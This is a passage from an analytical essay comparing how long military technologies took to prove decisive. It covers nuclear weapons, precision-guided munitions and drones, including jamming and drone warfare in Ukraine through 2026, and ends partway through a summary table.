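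Missiles eventually provided it, once they were in underground silos and submarines. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from an American environmental group, lists six American warheads on intercontinental missiles in 1959 and 7,000 for bombers. The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles began to enter silos in 1962. Smaller warheads made these missiles possible. The Nagasaki bomb was 60 inches across, whereas a 1958 bomb with a yield in the megaton range was 20 inches across and weighed about 2,500 pounds.

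In The National Interest, Krepinevich estimates that the nuclear revolution took roughly fifteen years. His figure covers the time the new kind of warfare took to mature. He does not say which years he means, but 1945 to 1960 fits best, because he includes ballistic missiles and the doctrine and organisations that went with them. The Soviet Union set up its Strategic Rocket Forces in December 1959, and the United States completed its first integrated plan for all its nuclear forces a year later. His figure is longer than the ten years to 1955 mainly because bombers with thermonuclear weapons could threaten to destroy a country before missiles were ready.

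The change in the balance could be dated even later, to September 1963, when General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy that the United States could do nothing to prevent unacceptable damage to itself in a nuclear war. American weapons then outnumbered Soviet ones by about seven to one, according to estimates that CNDP reprints. From this point, neither power could expect to gain anything worthwhile from an all-out war with the other.

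Some scholars think a lead still mattered. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to prevail in crises because it would suffer less if one escalated. McGinnis-Welsh rejects this theory in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory* and stresses secure second-strike forces. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits either view. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba when he was far behind in warheads, but the United States also had much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, doubts that technical leads were of much use. The Soviet Union eventually matched every one, from the hydrogen bomb to missile accuracy.

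### Why the first bomb came so quickly

Fear of Germany explains much of the early urgency. In 1939 a group of scientists in America, some of them refugees, believed that the Nazis were working towards a bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). The Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. With that money, engineers could build separate plants to enrich uranium in different ways, and reactors to make plutonium, before they knew which methods would work. In peacetime a treasury would probably have insisted on trying one method at a time.

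But money and war were not enough to produce a bomb. Germany had a head start in the science, but in 1942 its army judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up direct control of the research. Once everyone knew that a bomb could work, a country could build one without a world war. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, took four years from ordering an all-out effort in August 1945, and Britain took less than six from its decision in January 1947.

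The aim was also unusually clear. The scientists had to produce one kind of explosion, and they could use physics to predict roughly what to expect. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a small amount of one form of uranium would make a bomb that an aircraft could carry. They greatly underestimated the amount, but their conclusion was right. The designers were so confident in the uranium bomb that nobody tested one before Hiroshima. The Trinity test was of the more complicated plutonium design. Douhet had no such calculation to support his forecast that bombing would quickly break civilian morale.

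The aircraft to carry the bomb already existed. The B-29 programme cost more than the Manhattan Project and drew on four decades of work on engines and airframes, so the seven-year lag leaves out much of the work the weapon required. The bomb also reduced the need for accuracy, which bomber crews had struggled to achieve for years. The bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki missed its aiming point by well over a mile.

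The first use of nuclear weapons took very little new organisation. The Army Air Forces set up a single unit, the 509th Composite Group, on 17 December 1944 (National WWII Museum, *Delivering the Atomic Bombs*). It had one bomb squadron and its own transport aircraft, maintenance crews, police and engineers (Correll 2010, *Atomic Mission*). It bombed Hiroshima less than eight months after it was set up. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also thinks that nuclear weapons cost a great deal of money but demand little organisational change, according to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his 2010 book.

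Horowitz's description suits the attack on Japan better than the later threat to the Soviet Union. The attack took one squadron flying two missions against a country with almost no air defence left. To credibly threaten a continental power with its own bombs, SAC had to train hundreds of crews, secure foreign bases, learn to refuel bombers in the air and keep part of the force ready to leave within minutes. It was still working on the last of these at the end of the 1950s.

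## Precision strike: decisive against Iraq, unsettled between peers

Precision strike means finding particular targets and hitting them with guided weapons, which correct their course after launch. Germany and the Allies first used guided weapons successfully in 1943. In 1991, 48 years later, these weapons helped an American-led coalition defeat Iraq in six weeks. But Iraq was not a peer of the United States, and no two great powers have fought a war with guided weapons since 1945. It is therefore still unsettled whether precision strike has changed what one great power can do to another.

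The principle dates from 1898, when Nikola Tesla steered a small boat by radio in New York. Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* traces the first attempts at guided weapons to the First World War, when the technology fell far short of what their advocates wanted. German engineers were test-dropping radio-guided bombs by 1940, which is a reasonable date for the first device.

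In March 1943 German U-boats began firing torpedoes that homed on the sound of a ship, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007). The Allies had their own homing torpedo two months later, and Watts credits it with sinking 37 submarines by the end of the war. The best-known success came on 9 September 1943, when 15 German bombers attacked the Italian fleet as it sailed to surrender, just after Italy had made peace with the Allies. Each bomber carried one Fritz X, a heavy bomb that a crewman steered by radio as it fell. Two of the bombs sank the battleship *Roma*. By early 1944 Allied ships had transmitters to jam the radio link. Watts judges that none of these weapons had a major influence on the war.

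### From 176 bombs to two

At the start of the Vietnam War, American bombs missed by an average of 420 feet. According to Correll's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs*, the Air Force wanted a weapon that would routinely land within 30 feet of its target. It turned to a laser-guided bomb. One aircraft circled the target and held a laser beam on it for about 30 seconds while another dropped the bomb. A four-quadrant sensor in the bomb's nose detected the reflected light, and the bomb steered towards it. The bomb had to fall into a cone of reflected light that was about 6,000 feet across at a height of 12,000 feet and narrowed towards the ground.

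Two companies competed to build the bomb. Texas Instruments won partly because its design was cheap enough to test-drop eight times, twice as often as its rival's, and its accuracy improved as the tests went on. Crews dropped 76 of the new bombs in a combat trial between May and August 1968, and more than half were direct hits. In 1969 they dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version. About 85 percent guided properly, and those landed an average of 9.6 feet from the target.

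Hallion's figures for unguided bombs show how much this saved. He gives the number of 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet. His measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle in which half the bombs land. In Korea this was 1,000 feet, and the target required 1,100 bombs. In Vietnam it was 400 feet, and the target required 176. The number falls with the square of the error, because bombs scatter over an area. Cutting the error by a factor of 2.5 cuts the area by 6.25, and 1,100 divided by 6.25 is 176. (His Second World War figure of 9,070 bombs, for an error of 3,300 feet, is somewhat lower than this rule gives.)

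With an average miss of under ten feet, almost every bomb that guides properly will hit a target of that size. One bomb therefore has about an 85 percent chance of a hit, and two have a chance of 1 − 0.15², or about 98 percent, of at least one. Two guided bombs are slightly more likely to hit the target than 176 unguided ones, which Hallion estimates would have taken 44 aircraft to deliver. The 1969 results are probably too favourable, since the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam and its crews faced weaker defences elsewhere. Cloud, smoke and haze could also stop the sensor from detecting the laser.

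The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam was a harder test. Between 1965 and 1968 American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it and lost 11 planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, 14 aircraft attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support. Trains could not cross for the rest of the year, although trucks soon could.

### The same number of bombs in 1972 and 1991

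The US Air Force had working laser-guided bombs in 1972 but spent most of the next two decades preparing to fight without relying on them. General John Vogt, who commanded the American air campaign in Vietnam that year and then took over the Air Force in Europe, pointed out that darkness or very bad weather would rule out using the bombs there for most of the year. The Air Force did little to find an alternative. In the late 1980s it and the Navy successfully tested cheap guidance kits that did not need clear air, then neglected them until after the Gulf War. Watts suspects that status was also a factor, because fighter pilots had long judged each other by their skill at dropping unguided bombs.

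The Air Force also trusted the bombing computer of its new F-16 fighter, which was very accurate in peacetime practice. From a height of 3,500 feet, an error of five thousandths of a radian put a bomb about 25 feet from its target. Over Iraq, guns and shoulder-fired missiles forced pilots to release bombs from as high as 18,000 feet, where the same error meant missing by about 127 feet, too far to destroy a tank or a concrete aircraft shelter.

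Guided weapons made up only about 9 percent of the tonnage that the coalition dropped in 1991, but they probably did about three-quarters of the damage to Iraq's most important targets. American aircraft dropped 8,977 laser-guided bombs, according to the sum of Watts's figures for the Air Force and the Navy. Krepinevich notes in The National Interest that they had also dropped roughly nine thousand in South-East Asia in 1972. He concludes that the Gulf War was not yet a military revolution, because American forces fought it without dramatically new doctrine or organisation. He sees it, like Cambrai, as an early sign of what new weapons might later do.

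The comparison is fair for the bombs, but in 1972 Vogt had only six pods that let an aircraft aim a laser while manoeuvring over strong defences, and he lost two of them in July. In 1991 the coalition had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and attack them with laser-guided bombs, many of which could do so at night. The F-117 stealth aircraft, which radar could hardly detect, attacked Iraq's air defences in the first hours and opened the way for other aircraft. Two prototype radar planes tracked vehicles on the ground. The 1991 campaign lasted six weeks, whereas the 1972 bombing went on for months.

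In *The New Military Revolution*, Echevarria and Shaw (1992) argue that a new style of war was emerging in the campaign against Iraq, and that older methods were still present because old and new always overlap for a time. They also consider the evidence against this view. B-52 bombers from the 1950s made a vital contribution, Iraq's mobile missile launchers escaped the most advanced sensors, and the coalition's flanking attack resembled one from the American Civil War. American tanks also destroyed Iraqi tanks at ranges of 3,000 metres or more with unguided shells, so guided weapons were not solely responsible for the ground victory.

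Precision bombing also depended on good intelligence. In February 1991 American aircraft hit a Baghdad bunker that planners had identified as a command post, killing several hundred people sheltering inside. Hallion notes that the political reaction halted the bombing of the city for ten days.

Precision strike seems to have been decisive against Iraq. It crippled a large army and its air defences before the ground attack, which then took only 100 hours. But Iraq had no comparable weapons or sensors to hit back with, and Watts wrote in 2007 that the United States had still never fought an opponent that had them.

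### Fear of a war in Europe

Precision strike may still have changed the balance in Europe without a war. In the 1970s the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about three times as many tanks, guns and armoured carriers as NATO in Europe. NATO officers expected the Soviet army to attack in waves and feared that fresh divisions would arrive faster than NATO could defeat the ones in front. Bombing the fresh divisions on their way to the front with unguided weapons would have been very difficult unless the weapons were nuclear.

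In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency began Assault Breaker, a programme to attack columns of vehicles far behind the front. An aircraft with a new kind of radar would find the moving vehicles, and missiles would then fly to the area and release small munitions over them. One type, Skeet, scanned the ground with an infrared sensor and fired a slug of metal down at any tank it detected. In tests in New Mexico the missiles and munitions succeeded against stationary targets, with the radar on the ground instead of in an aircraft. An American military journal published at least one of the results in late 1982. In November 1984 NATO adopted a plan to attack Soviet follow-on forces, but the full system was not ready before the Cold War ended. A radar aircraft of the kind it needed entered regular service only in 1997.

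Soviet officers took the idea seriously and called such a combination of sensors, automated command and guided weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned in the army's newspaper that new conventional weapons could become at least ten times as destructive, bringing them closer to weapons of mass destruction. He expected them to spread the fighting immediately from the border to a country's whole territory.

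There is little sign that precision strike led the Soviet Union to give up any aim, so its decisive effect probably does not date from this warning. *Understanding the Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Precision Strike*, from CSBA, the American research institute that also published Watts, claims that precision strike could have evened the odds against the Warsaw Pact and so helped to keep the peace in Europe. But nuclear weapons had already made a war there extremely dangerous for both sides, and Mikhail Gorbachev had pressing economic and political reasons for the large cuts to Soviet forces that he announced in December 1988.

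Ogarkov's alarm is also weaker evidence than it looks. He was arguing for more spending on advanced weapons, and he lost his post within months. The Pentagon was also trying to cause such alarm. Andrew Marshall, who ran its office for long-term assessments, recalls in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that his office noticed the Soviet concern in the 1970s and thought it useful to intensify that concern by investing further in these systems. And NATO could not yet have carried out the attack that Soviet officers feared.

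### What jamming did in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began the first long war in which both sides have used guided weapons heavily and been able to interfere with each other's. Small attack drones have become the most numerous of these weapons, but guided rockets, shells and glide bombs are more like those used against Iraq in 1991.

Guided rockets worked very well for Ukraine at first. From June 2022 it used American HIMARS launchers to hit ammunition depots, headquarters and the bridges that supplied Russian troops in the city of Kherson. The rockets and months of pressure from Ukrainian ground forces clearly contributed to Russia's withdrawal from the city that November.

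These rockets, like many guided shells and bombs, rely partly on satellite navigation. The satellite signals are extremely faint at ground level, so a fairly low-powered transmitter nearby can drown them out. The weapon must then rely on inertial guidance, which estimates its position from its own movements and becomes less accurate the longer it flies. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and that Russian adaptation cut this to 6 percent within about six weeks. The underlying data are not public, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

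Russian glide bombs have gone through a longer cycle. These are mostly old bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, which aircraft can release 40 kilometres or more from the target, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. In 2024 Russia was dropping up to 100 a day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian jammers confuse Russia’s glide bombs, ending “golden era” of precision strikes* (2025) reports that Ukraine then deployed enough jammers to make many of them miss widely. An unofficial channel of the Russian air force, which had once claimed an accuracy of five metres, admitted in February 2025 that the bombs had been at their most effective only briefly. By March Russia was reportedly jamming Ukraine's American and French bombs too, although Euromaidan Press' *Russia just figured out how to jam American and French smart bombs* (2025) notes that the French bombs had inertial guidance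 as a backup.

Russia responded to jamming with better antennas. An antenna with several elements can compare how a signal reaches each one and cancel whatever comes from a jammer's direction, and with more elements it can cancel more jammers. According to UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate*, Russia began with four elements and by 2026 was widely using sixteen, sometimes with two such antennas on one bomb.

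Texty, a Ukrainian data-journalism site, tried to measure the result from satellite photographs. It counted how often bombs hit places where troops might hide, such as the lines of trees between fields, and compared this with what random scatter would produce. Slovo i Dilo's *Российские УАБы в 2026 году стали значительно точнее и устойчивее к РЭБ* (2026) reports that Texty counted 704 craters on one stretch of the front in June 2025. Of these, 285 lay outside open fields, only 1.3 times the number expected from random scatter. On another stretch, between May and July 2026, the rate was between nearly 2 and 3.5 times random. The comparison is indirect, because nobody outside the Russian air force knows what the crews were aiming at, and the two stretches may have differed in other ways. But it agrees with what Ukrainian soldiers report. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest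 to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) also finds that Russian air attacks behind the front have become more precise since late 2025.

Ukraine has since introduced a new jammer. Its developers claim that it reduced the bombs' effectiveness to zero, and that 869 bombs dropped in one month along 700 kilometres of front lightly wounded eight soldiers, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina a dezvoltat un nou sistem de război electronic*. Texty's photographs from the following months show only a slight fall in accuracy between May and July, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The developers have an obvious interest in making it, though the jammers may work well where Ukraine has enough of them.

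The accuracy of a satellite-guided weapon depends heavily on what the enemy has had time to build. In 1991 Iraq had almost no time to build anything and little suitable equipment, so that war is a poor guide to how the same weapons would perform against a peer.

### Still waiting for a peer

The table leaves the last column open because no war between peers has yet tested these weapons on a large scale.

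| Start | To 1984: Soviet warnings | To 1991: Iraq | To a war between peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-steered boat, 1898 | 86 | 93 | more than 128 |
| First combat use, 1943 | 41 | 48 | more than 83 |
| Laser-guided bombs in combat, 1968 | 16 | 23 | more than 58 |

The war in Ukraine does not settle whether precision strike is decisive between peers, because Russia is much larger and richer than Ukraine, which has depended on other countries for many of its guided weapons. The best argument for counting the war anyway is that Russia, a great power, lost the city of Kherson partly because of guided rockets. But Russia kept most of the territory it had taken, and neither side has since won a decisive victory with guided rockets, shells or glide bombs.

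If the test requires a war between peers, precision strike is a censored case, with a lag that has not yet ended more than 83 years after its first combat use. If a decisive effect against any substantial opponent is enough, the lag ends in 1991, after 48 years. That is a better end date than 1984, because the outcome in Iraq is documented and the Soviet fears were about a system NATO did not have.

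For much of those 83 years, no second power could have fought such a war. Watts argues that from the late 1980s only the United States could afford the full combination of guided weapons, satellites and other sensors. In 2007 he saw only China as a possible long-term competitor.

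## Drones: a century of development and the war in Ukraine

Drones have made guided attacks so cheap that an army can use thousands of weapons a day. By early 2025, drones were causing most of the casualties on both sides in Ukraine, 108 years after the first pilotless aircraft flew under radio control. No great power has yet used them to win anything important from another or to deny it anything important, so drones are a censored case, like precision strike.

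### Where to start the count

By 1916 Britain was developing an aircraft controlled by radio, as Tesla's boat of 1898 had been. Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* dates the first successful test to March 1917, the device date used here. In October 1918 the US Army flew the Kettering Bug, a small biplane that carried a bomb and had no radio link. A gyroscope held it on course, and a counter stopped the engine after a set number of turns so that the aircraft fell on its target. The First World War ended before the Army could use it in combat. The first combat use of drones came in 1944, when US Navy crews used television pictures to steer drones loaded with explosives into Japanese positions in the Pacific.

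Each later advance in drones gives a reason to start the count later. From 1964 American jet drones photographed North Vietnam and southern China, flying about 3,400 missions in eleven years. No air force had relied on drones on that scale before. In June 1982 Israel sent small drones with television cameras over Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon so commanders could watch their targets live. Israel used decoys to get the Syrians to switch on their radars, and its aircraft and artillery destroyed most of the batteries in an afternoon. But other weapons still usually had to attack the targets that drones found. In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator drone, and that October the United States used armed Predators in Afghanistan.

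| Start | To early 2025: main cause of casualties in Ukraine | To a change between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| British radio-controlled aircraft, 1917 | 108 | more than 109 |
| First combat use, 1944 | 81 | more than 82 |
| Reconnaissance over Vietnam, 1964 | 61 | more than 62 |
| Live video in Lebanon, 1982 | 43 | more than 44 |
| Armed Predator, 2001 | 24 | more than 25 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 5 | more than 6 |
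| Full-scale war in Ukraine, 2022 | 3 | more than 4 |

Either 2001 or 2022 is a fairer starting point than 1917 for judging how quickly armies learned to use the technology they had, because much of the long lag was a wait for components, as it was with Hülsmeyer's ship detector. The drones that cause most of the deaths in Ukraine depend on light batteries, tiny cameras and cheap chips, which manufacturers developed mainly for phones and other consumer goods, and nobody could have built such a drone in 1950. Counting from 1917 treats the drone like the aeroplane, whose lag began with the first machine that flew.

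### Nagorno-Karabakh

Before 2022 the best-known evidence for a drone revolution was the 44-day war of 2020, in which Azerbaijan recovered territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones, which carry small guided bombs, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and dive into it.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* how these aircraft got past Armenia's air defences. Azerbaijan converted about sixty old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and used some as bait. When Armenian crews turned on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions and became targets for missiles and loitering munitions. A Turkish jamming system blinded other radars. Most of Armenia's missiles were designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and several types could not reach a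 TB2 at its usual height. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around sixty air-defence systems early in the war.

Armenia later brought in newer missiles and Russian jammers, and the drones became less effective. But there was too little of the new equipment, and it came too late. Fog kept the drones out of the most important battle, for the town of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the town, then fought about 2,000 defenders at close range. Armenia surrendered soon after the town fell.

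The drones clearly helped Azerbaijan, but it was already the stronger side. Its defence budget in 2020 was $2.2 billion, compared with Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey supplied it with equipment and skilled crews. The war showed what drones could add to a stronger army fighting an opponent with old air defences.

### Cheap parts and millions of drones

A TB2 costs millions of dollars, whereas the most common drones in Ukraine cost hundreds. These are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles and flies the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a single soldier. Ukrainians began by adapting Chinese commercial models, often in small workshops close to the units that used them.

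Production then grew quickly. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, reports that Ukraine made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small FPVs. The Hoover Institution puts Ukrainian use of small FPV drones at about 10,000 a day, or 3.65 million a year, which is consistent with his figure. Ukraine's defence ministry says its procurement agency contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026).

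Long-range drones became cheaper too. Since late 2022 Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds itself, and by early 2026 it was sometimes launching almost a thousand in a night. A Patriot missile costs far more than a Shahed, so Ukraine developed small interceptor drones to destroy them. Forces News reports doubts that these would work as well elsewhere. Ukrainian crews have time to track a Shahed because it has a long way to fly, but in the Baltic states NATO would need thousands of interceptors to build an effective barrier.

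Software on board some drones takes over for the last part of the flight, when trees, hills or a jammer often cut the radio link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and a New Phase of the War* (2026) describes a more advanced example, the Hornet, which has a range of 150 kilometres and can operate without satellite navigation or a radio link. The paper also claims that Russian jamming does not work against the Hornet, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

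Zagorodnyuk believes that drones are causing a revolution, but he writes that fully autonomous weapons are still immature and often disappoint in battle. He adds that most of the "intelligence" in drone warfare still comes from people.

### How large a share of the losses?

The British politician Tugendhat writes in *Drone Wars* that artillery caused 90 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine in the summer of 2023, and that eighteen months later drones caused 70 to 80 percent. In January 2026 Latvia's intelligence service attributed the same share of casualties on both sides to drones, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*. Latvia supports Ukraine, but it has less reason than the Ukrainian government to exaggerate what Ukrainian drone units have done. The Australian Army Research Centre cites an assessment that small drones account for 60 to 70 percent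 of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

President Volodymyr Zelensky gave higher figures in a speech quoted in hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). He said that drones destroyed over 80 percent of Russian targets and had hit 819,737 of them in 2025. If Ukraine used about 4 million drones that year, it scored roughly one hit for every five drones. This ratio is only a rough guide to how often an attack succeeds, because some drones only observe and others drop bombs on many flights.

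Ukraine's defence ministry publishes the most detailed count of Russian casualties from drones. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) explains that units record each hit on video in Delta, the army's shared battlefield-information system, and a government body called Brave1 checks it. By this count, drones killed or seriously wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September 2026, about 70 percent of the 46,230 casualties from all causes that the General Staff reported. Units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have reason to film their attacks carefully and to claim as many hits as they can.

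Drones' estimated share of casualties also depends heavily on the total used. Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) attributes 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones. But the ministry's monthly figures, reprinted in *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026), show almost as many drone casualties in September as in March, when there were 33,989. If the percentages for both months were right, other weapons would have caused about 1,400 Russian casualties in March and about 13,500 in September. The two totals more likely came from different counting methods. A share of 70 to 80 percent since early 2025 is the safest estimate.

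### From jammers to fibre to nets

In February 2024, the American research institute CNAS (2024) judged that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones. Jammers could cut the radio link between pilot and drone.

That year Russia began using FPV drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Commands and video pass along the fibre, so a jammer has no radio signal to disrupt. However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. The Modern War Institute calls this a return to an older method, since armies and navies had long guided some missiles and torpedoes by wire.

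By July 2025 Russian drones, many of them controlled through fibre-optic cables, threatened every road into the towns of Kostyantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces put up nets along the main supply roads to catch them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* concludes that the strikes on Ukrainian vehicles were helping Russia to advance quickly near Pokrovsk after months of slow progress. In less than eighteen months, jamming had gone from being the best defence against drones to having no effect on many Russian ones.

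Ukraine then did much the same to Russian supply lines with longer-range drones. The Institute for the Study of War recorded 41 of these mid-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March. In February Ukraine also restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which Russian pilots had been using to control long-range drones.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, judged in December 2025 that the drone war had been moving in Russia's favour since late 2024, according to hirado.hu. Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine had gained the advantage. By these assessments, Russia's advantage lasted little more than a year.

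### The case against a revolution

Calcara and colleagues tested three common claims: that drones favour the attacker by slipping past air defences, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found little support for any of these claims. In their view, radar and guided missiles have made the air so dangerous since the 1960s that success depends on finding the enemy while staying hidden. They call this a "hider-finder" competition and argue that drones are part of it.

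Their conclusions covered only the drones of the time, particularly large ones such as the TB2, and still appear to be right about those. Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who thought Russian air defences would have a 90 percent chance of shooting down a Gray Eagle, a comparable American drone. Small drones are harder to dismiss for being easy to shoot down, because an army can lose thousands of them and keep attacking.

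The war in Ukraine gives a different answer to each of the three claims:

- **Attack:** drones have mostly favoured the defender so far, because they make it hard for troops to gather or move without someone seeing them. Zagorodnyuk accepts this, although he disagrees with Calcara and colleagues about whether there has been a revolution.
- **Weak states:** Ukraine has held back a much larger army partly with drones, which is good evidence that they can help the weaker side. But Russia has them too, and Ukraine also had artillery, air defences and a great deal of Western aid.
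- **Close combat:** infantry still have to take and hold ground, even if drones kill many of them on the way. One Russian war blogger claimed in March 2026 that 80 to 90 percent of Russian losses occurred before soldiers reached the front line, but gave no source.

The evidence on long-range attack is also mixed. *Precise Mass in Action*, an article in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research body, finds that Ukraine's one-way attack drones can have a strategic impact on Russia. A RUSI report, as summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025), finds that Russia can shoot down most of these drones around the targets it chooses to defend. Both findings can be true because Russia is too large to protect every refinery and depot.

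The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues more broadly for continuity in Military Times' *Why New Tech Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare in Ukraine* (2023). In the first year and a half of the war, Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they had started with. Germany's tank losses in 1943, including replacements, came to 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of that year, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Biddle also estimates that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First, which he sees as a steady increase over a century. He argues that armies respond to more lethal weapons by spreading out and using cover, so the results change much less than the weapons do.

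Much of this evidence is now out of date. Biddle's calculation assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, which was reasonable in 2023 but is not now. His comparison of tank losses is also weaker, because Germany kept attacking with tanks in 1943 despite its losses, whereas a Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. His point about adaptation holds up better, since Russian attackers now often move in groups of a few soldiers and rely on concealment, much as he would expect.

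### Stalemate first, drones second

Some sceptics think drones look revolutionary only because both armies fight badly. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) withdraw their earlier view that drones were the start of a revolution. They now argue that drones do well against Russian troops who cannot coordinate tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, and that a better army would push forward and overrun the drone crews. An article in Foreign Affairs notes that neither side controls the air and neither has managed large-scale armoured manoeuvre since mid-2023.

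The order of events supports them up to a point. The front had largely stopped moving by late 2023, when artillery was still causing most of the casualties, so drones did not create the stalemate, though they may well be keeping it in place. Jack Watling argues in RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that an attacking force can begin with everything it needs and lose essential parts on the way. If drones and other guided weapons destroy the mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, the tanks behind them cannot get through. Better training would help but would not remove this problem. Nobody has yet seen how a well-trained army with a strong air force would cope.

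Evidence from outside Ukraine does not settle the question either. In 2026 Iran used large numbers of Shahed-type drones against American forces and their Gulf allies. The Hoover Institution reports that Iranian drones damaged an early-warning radar in Qatar worth 1.1 billion dollars. Zagorodnyuk argues that the attacks exposed the limits of advanced Western defences, because shooting down a cheap drone often took a much more expensive missile. This is good evidence that the problem is not limited to Ukraine. But Iran is not a peer of the United States, and it also used ballistic missiles, so the attacks do not show how drones would affect a war between great powers.

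### Tactics, the war and the great powers

Drones have clearly changed tactics. By September 2026 they could routinely find and hit troops up to 20 kilometres from the front. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes the dilemma this creates for commanders, who need to gather troops to take a position but lose them if they do. They have to keep their forces spread out, bring them together briefly and disperse them again. Ukraine also uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and they completed more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

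Drones have probably changed the course of the war too, mainly by inflicting heavy casualties on Russian troops as they advance. Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026) gives the Institute for the Study of War's estimate that Russia took 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, about 0.8 percent of Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?* (2026) gives an American estimate that Russia suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties from the start of the war to the end of 2025. Drones were not the only cause, and the Latvian intelligence service thinks that Western aid and political support will matter most to the outcome. Even so, drones have caused most of Russia's recent casualties, so Russia would almost certainly have advanced further if Ukraine had not had them.

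An effect on the balance between great powers is much harder to find, since Ukraine is not a great power. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian air bases and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers. The loss embarrassed Russia, but it could still deter the United States with its land-based and submarine-launched missiles. In September 2025 nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO spent far more on stopping them than they had cost, but it did not give up any aim as a result. Its European members are changing their forces only slowly, according to the Dutch study *Lessons That Transfer* (HCSS, 2026). The Netherlands, for example, plans to recruit 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units.

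A war between great powers might also depend on who makes the drone parts. Kasapoglu writes in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine's drone production relies heavily on Chinese components, and that China dominates the supply of motors, sensors and battery cells. Ukraine could buy these parts because China was not fighting it. In a war with China, the United States would have to find other suppliers before it could use drones at anything like Ukraine's rate.

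## The lags side by side, and how far they can be trusted

Submarines, aircraft, tanks, radar and nuclear weapons have each changed what one great power could win from another or deny to it. Precision strike and drones have not yet done this, so their lags run to 2026. The table gives the five dates for each of the seven technologies, with the lags in years.

| | Principle | Programme | Device | First combat use | Decisive effect | Lag from programme | Lag from device |
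|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1938 | 1942 | 1945 | 1945 | 1955 | 13 | 10 |
| Submarine | 1776 | 1888 | 1900 | 1776 | 1917 | 29 | 17 |
| Tank | 1904 | 1915 | 1915 | 1916 | 1940 | 25 | 25 |
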